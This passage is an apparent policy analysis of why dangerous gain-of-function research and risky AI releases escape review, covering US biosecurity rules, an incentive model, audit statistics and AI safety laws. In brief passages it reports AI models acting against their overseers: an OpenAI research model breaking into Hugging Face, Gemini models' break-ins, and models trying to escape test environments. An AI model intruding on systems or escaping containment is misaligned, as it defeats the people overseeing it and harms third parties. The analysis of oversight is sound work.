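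Rappert identifies a less obvious limit of review, which is that reviewers look at one experiment or paper at a time. Most experiments and papers add only a little to what scientists already know, so reviewers can nearly always say that earlier work had revealed the danger. In 2005, scientists published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, after years of funded and published work towards it. A funder could have asked much earlier whether it wanted to support that line of research, but reviews of single projects gave it no occasion to do so.

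A broader definition, such as the one NIH applied in 2025, covers more cases, though not necessarily the right ones. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* cites reports that NIH-funded researchers and NIH's science policy office had trouble applying the new criteria consistently. If the people who wrote and used the rules disagreed about what they covered, the number of cases would depend partly on who classified the research.

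There is also good evidence that many scientists don't think about misuse. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at one leading American university who work directly with DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Seventy per cent of those asked had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13 per cent had received it on deliberate misuse and 7 per cent on the release of dangerous information. Among respondents who were not faculty members, the most common answer was that they had never, or almost never, considered whether someone might misuse their laboratory's materials or results.

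Greene and colleagues also asked respondents how often a typical scientist in the field should consider deliberate misuse and how often they did so themselves. Only two of 31 considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. But the sample is small, and most respondents worked in low-risk laboratories, so many of them may have had little to report.

Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens seem to be more alert to the risk of misuse. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss scientists who worked with harmful infectious agents said they already considered biosecurity when they designed experiments. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere, including among biosafety officers and managers. If that pattern holds more widely, scientists are least likely to recognize the risk in the fields that a list of pathogens is also least likely to cover.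 A scientist who makes a harmless virus more dangerous could then fall outside the rules and fail to notice the risk.

Journal editors can also miss dual-use concerns. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which only 7.7 per cent of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use", and another apparently thought it meant using two methods of peer review.

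In a National Academies survey, 30 per cent of the 82 scientists who said their work fell into one of the seven categories did not consider it dual-use research. Some may not have thought about misuse, while others may have given the same answer after thinking about it carefully and deciding that the risk was remote.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's launch reviews did not cover the model responsible, and staff missed or failed to act on early warning signs. A wider review rule would have helped with the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

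### A model of the decision to report

Suppose an investigator does recognise that her project needs review. Reporting it will delay her work, and the reviewers may stop it. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless someone catches her. In a simple model, she is better off reporting if

D + qV < pF

Here D is her loss from the delay, q is the chance that the reviewers stop the project, V is the project's value to her, p is the chance of being caught if she keeps quiet, and F is the penalty.

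Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delay from reporting costs 50 and that reporting carries a 40 per cent chance of losing a project worth 200. Reporting then has an expected cost of 50 + (0.4 × 200) = 130. If the penalty for staying silent is 1,000, silence has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of being caught is below 130 ÷ 1,000, or 13 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the funder enforces the penalty. If it does so in only one in ten of the cases it discovers, an investigator who is certain to be caught faces an expected penalty of 100. That is less than the 130 she would lose by reporting, so she would do better to keep quiet. NIH's mild response to Edward Hammond's complaints about biosafety committees suggests that such weak enforcement is plausible.

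Vague definitions also give a researcher more reason not to report. Suppose she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that her project meets the definition. Reporting delays the project whatever the committee decides, but she can lose the project, or incur the penalty for not reporting, only if it meets the definition. Her expected loss from reporting falls to 50 + (0.2 × 0.4 × 200) = 66, but the expected penalty if she is caught not reporting falls further, to 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The break-even chance of being caught therefore rises to 66 ÷ 200, or 33 per cent.

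The Federal Select Agent Program's record fits the model. The programme inspects laboratories, and breaches have led to fines. Most of the requests laboratories sent it were about experiments that turned out not to need permission. But the programme also encourages laboratories to ask, which may matter as much as the fear of a fine.

Surveys support the idea that reporting burdens scientists personally, but not that the burden is always heavy. Most of the researchers surveyed by Greene and colleagues thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks, and only seven thought they encouraged it. Yet respondents rated the burden of dealing with deliberate misuse at an average of 2.7 on a five-point scale, where five was a great deal. For dangerous information, the average rose from 2.4 when researchers were designing a project to 3.3 when they were writing it up. A scientist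 who notices a problem late therefore has more reason to ignore it, when her funder also has less power to change the work.

The model leaves out several things that affect real decisions:

- **Duty:** 82 per cent of those whom Greene and colleagues asked about deliberate misuse agreed at least slightly that considering it was their responsibility, whatever their job description said. Many people report a risk because they think it is right.
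- **Reputation:** a scientist whom colleagues catch hiding a dangerous project may never recover professionally. But reporting can also harm her if it brings publicity and political attacks.
- **Benefits of review:** a committee can improve the project, and shares the blame if something goes wrong.
- **Harm to other people:** the investigator bears the whole cost of a delay, while almost all the cost of a pandemic would fall on others. Silence can be the cheaper choice for her and a terrible one for everyone else.

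The model explains why someone might hide a project, but nobody has shown how often this happens. Surveys of burdens and pressures don't measure concealment, and a scientist who has concealed a project may not admit it even anonymously. The conflict of interest is still real. According to Rappert, it was one reason a University of Maryland research centre proposed independent peer review by people with scientific and security expertise. Scientists tend to prefer the existing arrangement. Almost 90 per cent of respondents in the National Academies survey thought the lead investigator should make the first assessment.

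### Competition between AI developers

A major launch is reviewed without a developer's staff having to volunteer it, so the incentive to avoid trouble mostly affects how they interpret the results. They can decide that a model falls just short of a threshold, or that a rule doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's reading of its ambiguous rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex may have been technically sound, but it also suited the company.

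Competition makes delay more damaging to a company, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. A six-week review would use up half of a three-month lead. The company itself would largely decide the penalty for skipping the review.

Some accounts suggest that companies have kept quiet when it suited them. Microsoft confirmed Daniel Kokotajlo's main point about the GPT-4 test in India only after first denying it, and Google disclosed its Gemini model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. Neither case shows what the people involved were thinking, and a slow internal investigation could also explain Google's delay.

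Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, which is evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution. Restraint may therefore cost companies less than they fear, though investors might react differently if only one company kept delaying while its rivals launched better products.

### The virologists' case

Many virologists think few cases reach high-level review because few need to. According to *Virology under the Microscope*, the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and the rare ones that could already face strict oversight. On this view, a panel with four cases is working as intended, while local committees handle everything else.

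In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) describe the problems that broader oversight could cause. Some pathogens become weaker in the laboratory, so scientists routinely grow them in animals to keep them virulent. A broad rule against increasing virulence might send this routine work to a federal panel. Surveillance and vaccine research have to keep up with a spreading virus, and even a fast review would slow them down. Lowen and colleagues also worry that poorer institutions would give up microbiology because they couldn't afford the paperwork, and that the United States would come to depend on other countries for vaccines.

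These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can point to the vaccine that a delayed project would have produced. Scientists raised them again in response to the July 2026 policy. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap a new oversight committee would fill. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the categories of research in the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

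Lowen and colleagues argue that scientists don't fully understand what makes even the best-studied pathogens spread or cause disease, so a well-informed committee may be unable to predict the result of an experiment. This is awkward for their own side, because if they are right, nobody can be confident that the projects left out of review were safe. They also agree that oversight should apply regardless of who pays for the research, and that the DURC definition should no longer require that someone could "directly" misapply the results.

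### The biosecurity critics' case

Critics argue that a low chance of disaster isn't enough to excuse a project from review, because the possible harm is so large. A hypothetical experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed a million people would cause 100 deaths on average. Michael Osterholm and David Relman, two former members of the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, made a similar argument about one of the 2012 bird flu studies. They thought the danger was so grave, and the benefits so unclear, that the precautionary principle justified withholding part of the work.

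Rappert argues that reviewers usually presume research will bring benefits and expect anyone who objects to prove the risk. Reviewers rarely have information about who might misuse a result or what those people could do, and they have no accepted method for estimating the danger. Reviewers who start from this presumption will almost never conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, however many cases they receive. The presumption could therefore explain a lack of refusals.

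Critics can point to the NSABB's handling of the bird flu studies. The board first recommended withholding some details, then reversed its decision after receiving new information. One member complained in a letter that the board had been biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. Other members could reply that they changed their minds because of the new evidence.

The critics can name few dangerous projects that should have gone to review and didn't, which weakens their case. Public disputes such as the one over the Wuhan grant are about what officials could have predicted. GAO found that HHS had no assurance it was seeing every proposal it should, which is a good reason to look for missed projects but doesn't show how many there are. The two sides disagree most about what to do in the meantime. Virologists want evidence that projects are being missed before any reviews are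 added, but critics don't want to rely on so few reviews without evidence that it's safe to do so.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful test would be a blind second review. Someone outside the funding agency would draw a random sample of funded projects that nobody had referred, mix in some that had gone to the panel, and remove the names and outcomes. Independent experts would then judge whether each project meets the official definition and whether it needs a risk-benefit review regardless of the definition.

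If the experts judged that nearly all the unreferred projects were neither within the definition nor dangerous, dangerous work would probably be rare. If they often found dangerous projects that fell outside the definition, the definition would be too narrow. If they found projects that did meet the definition, interviews could help to establish whether the investigators had noticed. The referred projects would serve as a check on the experts, because any who failed to identify those would probably miss others too.

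Several experts would have to read each project, because they may disagree. Greene and colleagues mention a study in which experts differed widely on how much synthetic biology research had dual-use potential. The sample would also have to be large. If reviewers read 300 unreferred projects and found none that qualified, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Among several thousand projects, that would mean dozens had been missed.

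A blind review of final proposals would miss the projects that researchers had already made safer. To find those, someone would have to compare the versions that NIH funded with early drafts and notes of conversations with programme officers. To test the incentive explanation, someone would have to compare similar institutions with different review times, such as two weeks and two months. If the faster committees received more referrals for the same kind of research, fear of delay would be a likely reason for the difference.

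AI companies already have much of what a similar test would need, because they keep records of test runs and internal messages. An outside reviewer could compare when staff first noticed a warning sign with when someone with the power to stop the work heard about it. If nobody noticed the sign, better monitoring might help. If staff noticed it and said nothing for weeks, the reviewer would need to ask them why.

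## Which reforms address the causes?

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 will require every scientist who applies for federal life-science funding to state in writing whether her project is dangerous. Until now, a project that nobody flagged usually left no signed judgement to check later. In an article that Nextgov quotes, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave three principles behind the policy: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report those risks. Earlier US policies had a version of the second principle, but the outright ban on some research and most of the accountability are new.

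### A proposal under the July 2026 policy

Suppose the virologist from the opening section applies again once the policy is fully in effect. She still wants to know which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals. Before she submits anything, she has to decide which of three groups her project belongs to:

- DGOF research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to useful drugs, and could seriously harm society. No federal agency may fund it.
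- Potential DGOF research could potentially produce one of the same outcomes, with the same possible harm. An agency may fund it after the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has reviewed it.
- Everything else goes through ordinary scientific review, unless it involves a foreign partner that the policy restricts.

Her original plan probably falls into the first group, because she wants to find out how the virus becomes more transmissible by making it so. HHS's P3CO panel found a project on the same subject acceptable with changes in 2018, so the new policy may forbid work that the old panel would have allowed. She redesigns the study so that greater transmissibility is possible but isn't the aim. The proposal then goes through five steps:

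1. She signs an attestation that the work is potential DGOF research, and writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with her university's institutional review entity (IRE).
2. A university official, the institutional contact for DGOF research, certifies that the application is accurate. The university also attests that she classified it correctly.
3. The funding agency checks her attestation. If it is considering the proposal for funding, she and the IRE write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which go to the ITPRB.
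4. The ITPRB makes a recommendation, within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". In an emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a review within 30 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the IRE checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

A scientist whose project is harmless signs a negative attestation, and the second step still applies to her. The IRE and the ITPRB don't see her proposal unless someone disagrees with her or an auditor selects it.

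If the virologist's experiment unexpectedly starts to look like DGOF research, the policy also requires her to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Under such a rule, NIH would have had a clear reason to complain if EcoHealth had waited for its annual report to disclose the unexpected growth in Wuhan.

The membership requirements for the IRE are much like those of 2014. It needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. Its job has changed more, because it now writes the risk assessment with the investigator. This should improve her proposal but makes it harder for the members to judge it as outsiders.

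The ITPRB is further from the funder than NIAID's internal committee was, since one panel will serve every federal agency. Its members must include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and cybersecurity. It must publish their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report its recommendations to the public every year. These requirements meet much of what GAO asked HHS to do about the P3CO panel. But the policy doesn't require the ITPRB to give reasons, and HHS's summary of the 2024 refusal shows how little applicants can learn without them.

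The policy leaves the ITPRB's purpose unclear. According to the policy's table of research categories, the ITPRB reviews a project to ensure that it is not DGOF research, so the panel mainly decides whether projects meet a definition. But it also receives a risk-benefit assessment, as the P3CO panel did. The agency may fund potential DGOF research after review, yet the policy defines a risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. A strict panel could conclude that applicants must remove all potential danger before it approves a project.

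### Penalties

A scientist or university that breaks the policy may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may also treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by her employer. This gives universities a strong reason to check what their researchers sign, since one false attestation could threaten funding for all their other laboratories.

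The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly made a false claim for federal money. It also lets a private person who knows about the fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who saw a colleague hide a dangerous experiment could therefore start a case herself. Because NIH did not audit biosafety committees, a penalty that doesn't depend on NIH noticing the problem could matter a great deal.

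Harsh penalties can also discourage honesty. An investigator may lose her funding for failing "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research, even if she didn't mean to hide anything. The policy doesn't promise leniency to a scientist who realises a year late that she should have reported a result, so she might decide to say nothing. Aviation regulators have long protected pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and the agencies could offer similar protection in their guidance.

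### Is the wording clearer?

GAO's main complaint about the old framework was that HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". The new policy defines research that "has the potential" for an outcome as research that experts would generally expect to produce it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a 10 per cent chance of creating a pandemic virus would surely qualify, though it could have escaped review under either reading of the old phrase.

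The boundary between potential DGOF and DGOF research is much less clear. The policy sends a project to the ITPRB if it has a "non-trivial" chance of a dangerous result and bars it from funding if it poses a "substantial risk" of one, but gives no figure or example to separate the two. Two reasonable universities could disagree about whether a 10 per cent chance is substantial, so the same project could go to the ITPRB at one and be barred from funding at the other.

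The policy also drops the list of 15 agents and toxins. The term "biological agent" now covers nearly any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. Serious harm to society can mean a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, so the definition can cover a virus that infects millions of people but kills few. The government's biosecurity advisory board had wanted to close that gap in the 2017 framework.

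Scientists who want tighter rules disagree about whether these changes are an improvement. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, said that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to US standards, but said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

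Supporters think the critics exaggerate how much research is at stake. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could significantly endanger American lives. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, calls the policy excellent. In *Headwinds and harm*, he distinguishes research on dangerous viruses found in nature, which he thinks scientists have a duty to do, from research that makes viruses more dangerous. He accuses two of the policy's critics of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and challenges them to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that the dangerous kind helped produce.

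His challenge is fair, since GAO's experts disagreed on much the same point. But his distinction is clearer than the policy's. A study of how a natural tuberculosis strain becomes resistant to a drug can come close to meeting the definition, even if it has little to do with the laboratory-made pandemic viruses that worry him. Lipsitch's objection seems the strongest here, because he shares the policy's aim and still can't predict what it will forbid.

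### What can the audits show?

The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year. This is the closest any US policy has come to a blind second review, which would show whether dangerous projects are rare or are being overlooked.

Suppose scientists wrongly clear k projects in a year, and the ITPRB audits a quarter of the negative attestations. Each of those projects has a 75 per cent chance of escaping the audit. If the auditors recognise every wrongly cleared project they see, the chance that all k projects escape is 0.75 to the power k. The table compares this with a smaller audit and with auditors who recognise only half the wrongly cleared projects they see.

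| Wrongly cleared projects | All escape a 25% audit | All escape a 5% audit | All escape a 25% audit if auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 77.4% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 59.9% | 26.3% |
| 11 | 4.2% | 56.9% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 35.8% | 6.9% |

If good auditors checked a quarter of the attestations and found nothing wrong, we could be fairly confident that scientists had wrongly cleared no more than about ten projects. With eleven, the chance that the audit would miss them all is below 5 per cent. This holds whether scientists had signed 2,000 negative attestations or 50,000, and nobody could ever learn that much from the P3CO panel's caseload.

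The audit is much better at measuring the problem than at stopping it. Of ten wrongly cleared projects, auditors would find two or three on average, and the rest would go ahead. How well the audit deters scientists depends on how sure they are that their projects qualify. With the invented figures from the model of the decision to report, a 25 per cent chance of discovery would persuade an investigator to report a project she knew qualified, but not one she thought had only a one in five chance of qualifying.

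All of this assumes that the ITPRB uses its full allowance. Under the policy it "may" audit up to 25 per cent, so it could check 5 per cent or nothing and still comply. If it checked 5 per cent, its chance of missing every wrongly cleared project would fall below 5 per cent only if there were at least 59 of them. Workload might lead it to audit less than the maximum. If scientists signed 20,000 negative attestations in a year, auditing 25 per cent would mean reading 5,000 proposals, or about 20 every working day, and the same panel also has to make its recommendations within 90 days.

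The ITPRB may not have the right attestations to choose from, either. Agencies must send it all attestations "on all potential DGOF research" and restricted international research that they are considering for funding. Taken literally, this includes a negative attestation only when the agency has already decided that the scientist was wrong. The ITPRB would never receive attestations for projects that both the scientist and the agency had missed, which are the ones an audit most needs to find. A later sentence about auditing "all negative attestations" suggests that the drafters meant to include everything, but the agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

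The public may not learn the audit results, since the ITPRB's annual report has to cover its recommendations to agencies and the policy doesn't mention publishing the audits. To interpret the results, outsiders would need the number of negative attestations, the number the ITPRB audited, and the number its auditors thought were wrong, all of which would be easy to add to the report.

### Deadlines and delays

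Accounts of when the policy takes effect differ, partly because the policy, dated July 20, 2026, has several deadlines. Under section 4, agencies have 90 days, until October 18, to set up the ITPRB and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to set up their IREs and choose their institutional contacts. Section 1 gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance specific to their own missions. This may be separate from the guidance in section 4, or the two deadlines may conflict.

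Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November, which matches the deadline for guidance to institutions. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of scientific societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted the deadlines from the policy's White House release on July 28, which would move them to October 26 and November 25. NIH also promised guidance within 120 days in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and told researchers and NIH staff to read the policy in detail in the meantime.

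The agencies do not appear to have issued the guidance or named the ITPRB's members by December 2026. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page said that potential DGOF projects remained paused. Jones Day (2026) summarized new life-science rules on November 17, the day the guidance was due, and described the July policy without mentioning any guidance. This is weak evidence, because a law firm's summary could miss a new document, but it fits what happened to the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect in May 2025. In January 2025, NIH promised further details, including the forms that institutions would have to use. COGR, an association of research universities, and the microbiologists' and biosafety professionals' societies later jointly complained that NIH had not provided them.

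A delay is harmful this time because NIH will not lift the suspension until agencies have issued their guidance and the ITPRB exists. The ITPRB has no members, so scientists whose projects NIH paused in 2025 can't ask it for a decision. Universities would also have little time to prepare. If the guidance had arrived on November 17, they would have had 60 days, including the winter holidays, to set up committees and train their researchers.

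It isn't clear which universities need an IRE. Section 3 requires one at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, but section 4 requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science money. On the second reading, a small college with one federal grant to study plant growth would have to find five experts for a committee that might never receive a case.

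### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH published a separate draft policy on August 19, 2026, which would replace its guidelines on genetic research. The draft policy concerns laboratory safety and applies to institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), so a project could pass under it and still need review for misuse.

The current guidelines cover only work with altered or laboratory-made genetic material. The draft would also cover natural microbes that cause disease in people, as well as toxins and prions, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. According to NIH, an institution that receives any NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its research with these materials, including projects funded by others.

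NIH (2026) compares the draft with the current rules. Several of the changes affect how well the committees work and how much outsiders can learn about them:

| | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to comply | The institution registers its IBC and updates the list of members each year | A senior official signs an assurance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years |
| Minutes | Any format | A template that every IBC must use |
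| Accident reports | Public only on request | On the institution's website, including minor accidents that NIH doesn't need to hear about |
| Low-risk projects | The full committee must approve them | One member or a small group can approve certain types |
| Less strict containment | NIH must approve every request | NIH must approve only the first request for the more dangerous pathogens |

NIH has asked institutions to post their minutes since June 2025, but some contain almost no information. A required template would make it easier to compare institutions and spot omissions. But it can't make members think harder, and a committee could meet the requirement by writing "no concerns" in every box.

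Delegated review is probably the most useful change for an overworked committee. If one member can approve routine work with well-understood cell lines, the others have more time for experiments that could start an outbreak. But someone has to decide which projects are routine, and the draft would let a single member approve work with natural microbes in Risk Group 2, which can make people ill but rarely seriously. Undark found that many committees were already approving research through quick reviews. The draft would allow some of these reviews, so committees would need to keep honest minutes that show when they have used quick review beyond what the draft allows.

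The assurance gives NIH a document to enforce, and NIH could refuse to approve one from a university whose committee hardly ever met. It is unclear whether NIH would, given how seldom it has punished institutions for their IBCs. The comparison of the two sets of rules doesn't mention routine inspections.

None of this was in force by December 2026. NIH accepted comments until October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so it could not apply before April 2027.

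### Laws for AI developers

AI developers' review bodies already receive cases without a referral, so AI reforms have focused on what happens to the reviewers' advice and who can check it. Three US states have passed or drafted rules for the largest developers, and the European Union has a code describing how companies can comply with its AI Act.

**California's SB 53** took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, but the developer can change them at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

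Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court for an independent ruling on disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous rule. The fine is small. The law's main duties begin at annual revenue of $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company they cover.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which launch reviews tend to miss. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger. But it does not require an outside audit, and a company's summary of its own risks may leave out the disagreement that officials most need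 to see.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements for published safety plans, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Officials who work on the subject full-time could build expertise that an attorney general's office may lack, and could compare several companies' accounts of similar incidents.

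**Illinois' SB 315** goes further, with annual audits from 2028. Those audits could address a cause that published frameworks can't, because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its procedures, as Anthropic's outside firm does, will miss bad decisions. They would learn far more if they could also read the safety committee's advice and see when executives rejected it.

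**The EU code of practice** for general-purpose AI models appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them since August 2026. For the most capable models, companies that sign agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on risks and safeguards when they put a model on the market. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

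This adds a regulator and an outside tester alongside the internal committee. They help recognize dangers as well as enforce rules, since people who didn't build a model may notice what its developers missed. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. OpenAI's research model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal use only, and a similar model might never come under these rules.

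### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on controlling very capable AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

It adds little at OpenAI, which already had a board committee that could delay a release, or at Anthropic, which already had a yearly outside check. It could do more at a company with no such arrangements. An outside auditor might also get access more easily when a company has promised it publicly in front of its competitors. But if a company hires, pays and can replace its auditor, the auditor has a milder version of the conflict of interest that affects the company's own staff.

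Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can follow its research as it happens. Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised his company would do the same. No law required either company to make these public pledges or to keep them.

Of the AI measures, this one best fits the Hugging Face case. An evaluator present in May could have seen models trying to escape their test environments and asked why nobody had stopped the tests.

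Evaluators with full access may still be unable to act on what they find. The pledges would be more useful if evaluators could take warnings directly to the board, publish their conclusions without the company's permission, and keep their access after publishing unwelcome findings. Evaluators who spend years in a company's office may also come to see problems the way its staff do.

### Which causes remain?

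The table lists each reform with the causes it could affect. "Recognition" means noticing that work is dangerous, and "capacity" means having enough time and skill to review it properly.

| Reform | Status in December 2026 | Causes it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Issued, but the new review system was not yet working | Recognition, scope, incentives, secrecy, enforcement |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Not in force | Scope, capacity, secrecy, enforcement |
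| SB 53 (California) | In force | Incentives, secrecy, enforcement |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Secrecy, capacity of the regulator, enforcement |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | Enforcement |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary, but linked to binding law | Recognition, secrecy towards regulators, enforcement |
| White House accord | Signed; no legal force | Capacity, and enforcement only if companies cooperate |
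| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Recognition, secrecy |

In biology, the reforms address recognition more than the other causes. Everyone who applies for funding has to consider the question, and institutions must train their researchers in DGOF every year and keep a record of it. That would be a large change at a university like the one Greene and colleagues surveyed, where few researchers had received any training on deliberate misuse. But a scientist who signs the same form with every application may soon do so without thinking, which is another reason the audits matter.

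The July 2026 policy could make the shortage of capacity worse. It requires universities to appoint a new official, run new training, evaluate every life-science project and write longer assessments, but it provides no money for this. Many IBCs have no full-time employee. If the same few people have to take on the new work too, more projects will enter review and each may get less attention.

The scope of oversight has improved at institutions that take federal money, which must now look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that others pay for, whatever the pathogen, and report it to their main federal funder once a year. Boston University could no longer say it had no duty to report its hybrid coronavirus experiment if the work met the definition, though an annual report might arrive after the experiment was finished. A company or private institute with no federal money is only "strongly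 encouraged" to do the same, and may lose eligibility for federal money later if it does not. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all DGOF research in the United States, and a group of officials will explore the options for privately funded work. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains mostly outside the ban.

In most cases, AI developers can still decide for themselves at what point an ability counts as dangerous. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, but a vague framework commits it to less. If Nathan Calvin is right about the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, the attorney general would have little to enforce on internal deployment. Competition gives every developer a reason to keep its promises vague, and only a minimum standard that applies to all of them would remove that reason. The accord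 comes closest to covering all the leading American companies, but it is the one measure without penalties.
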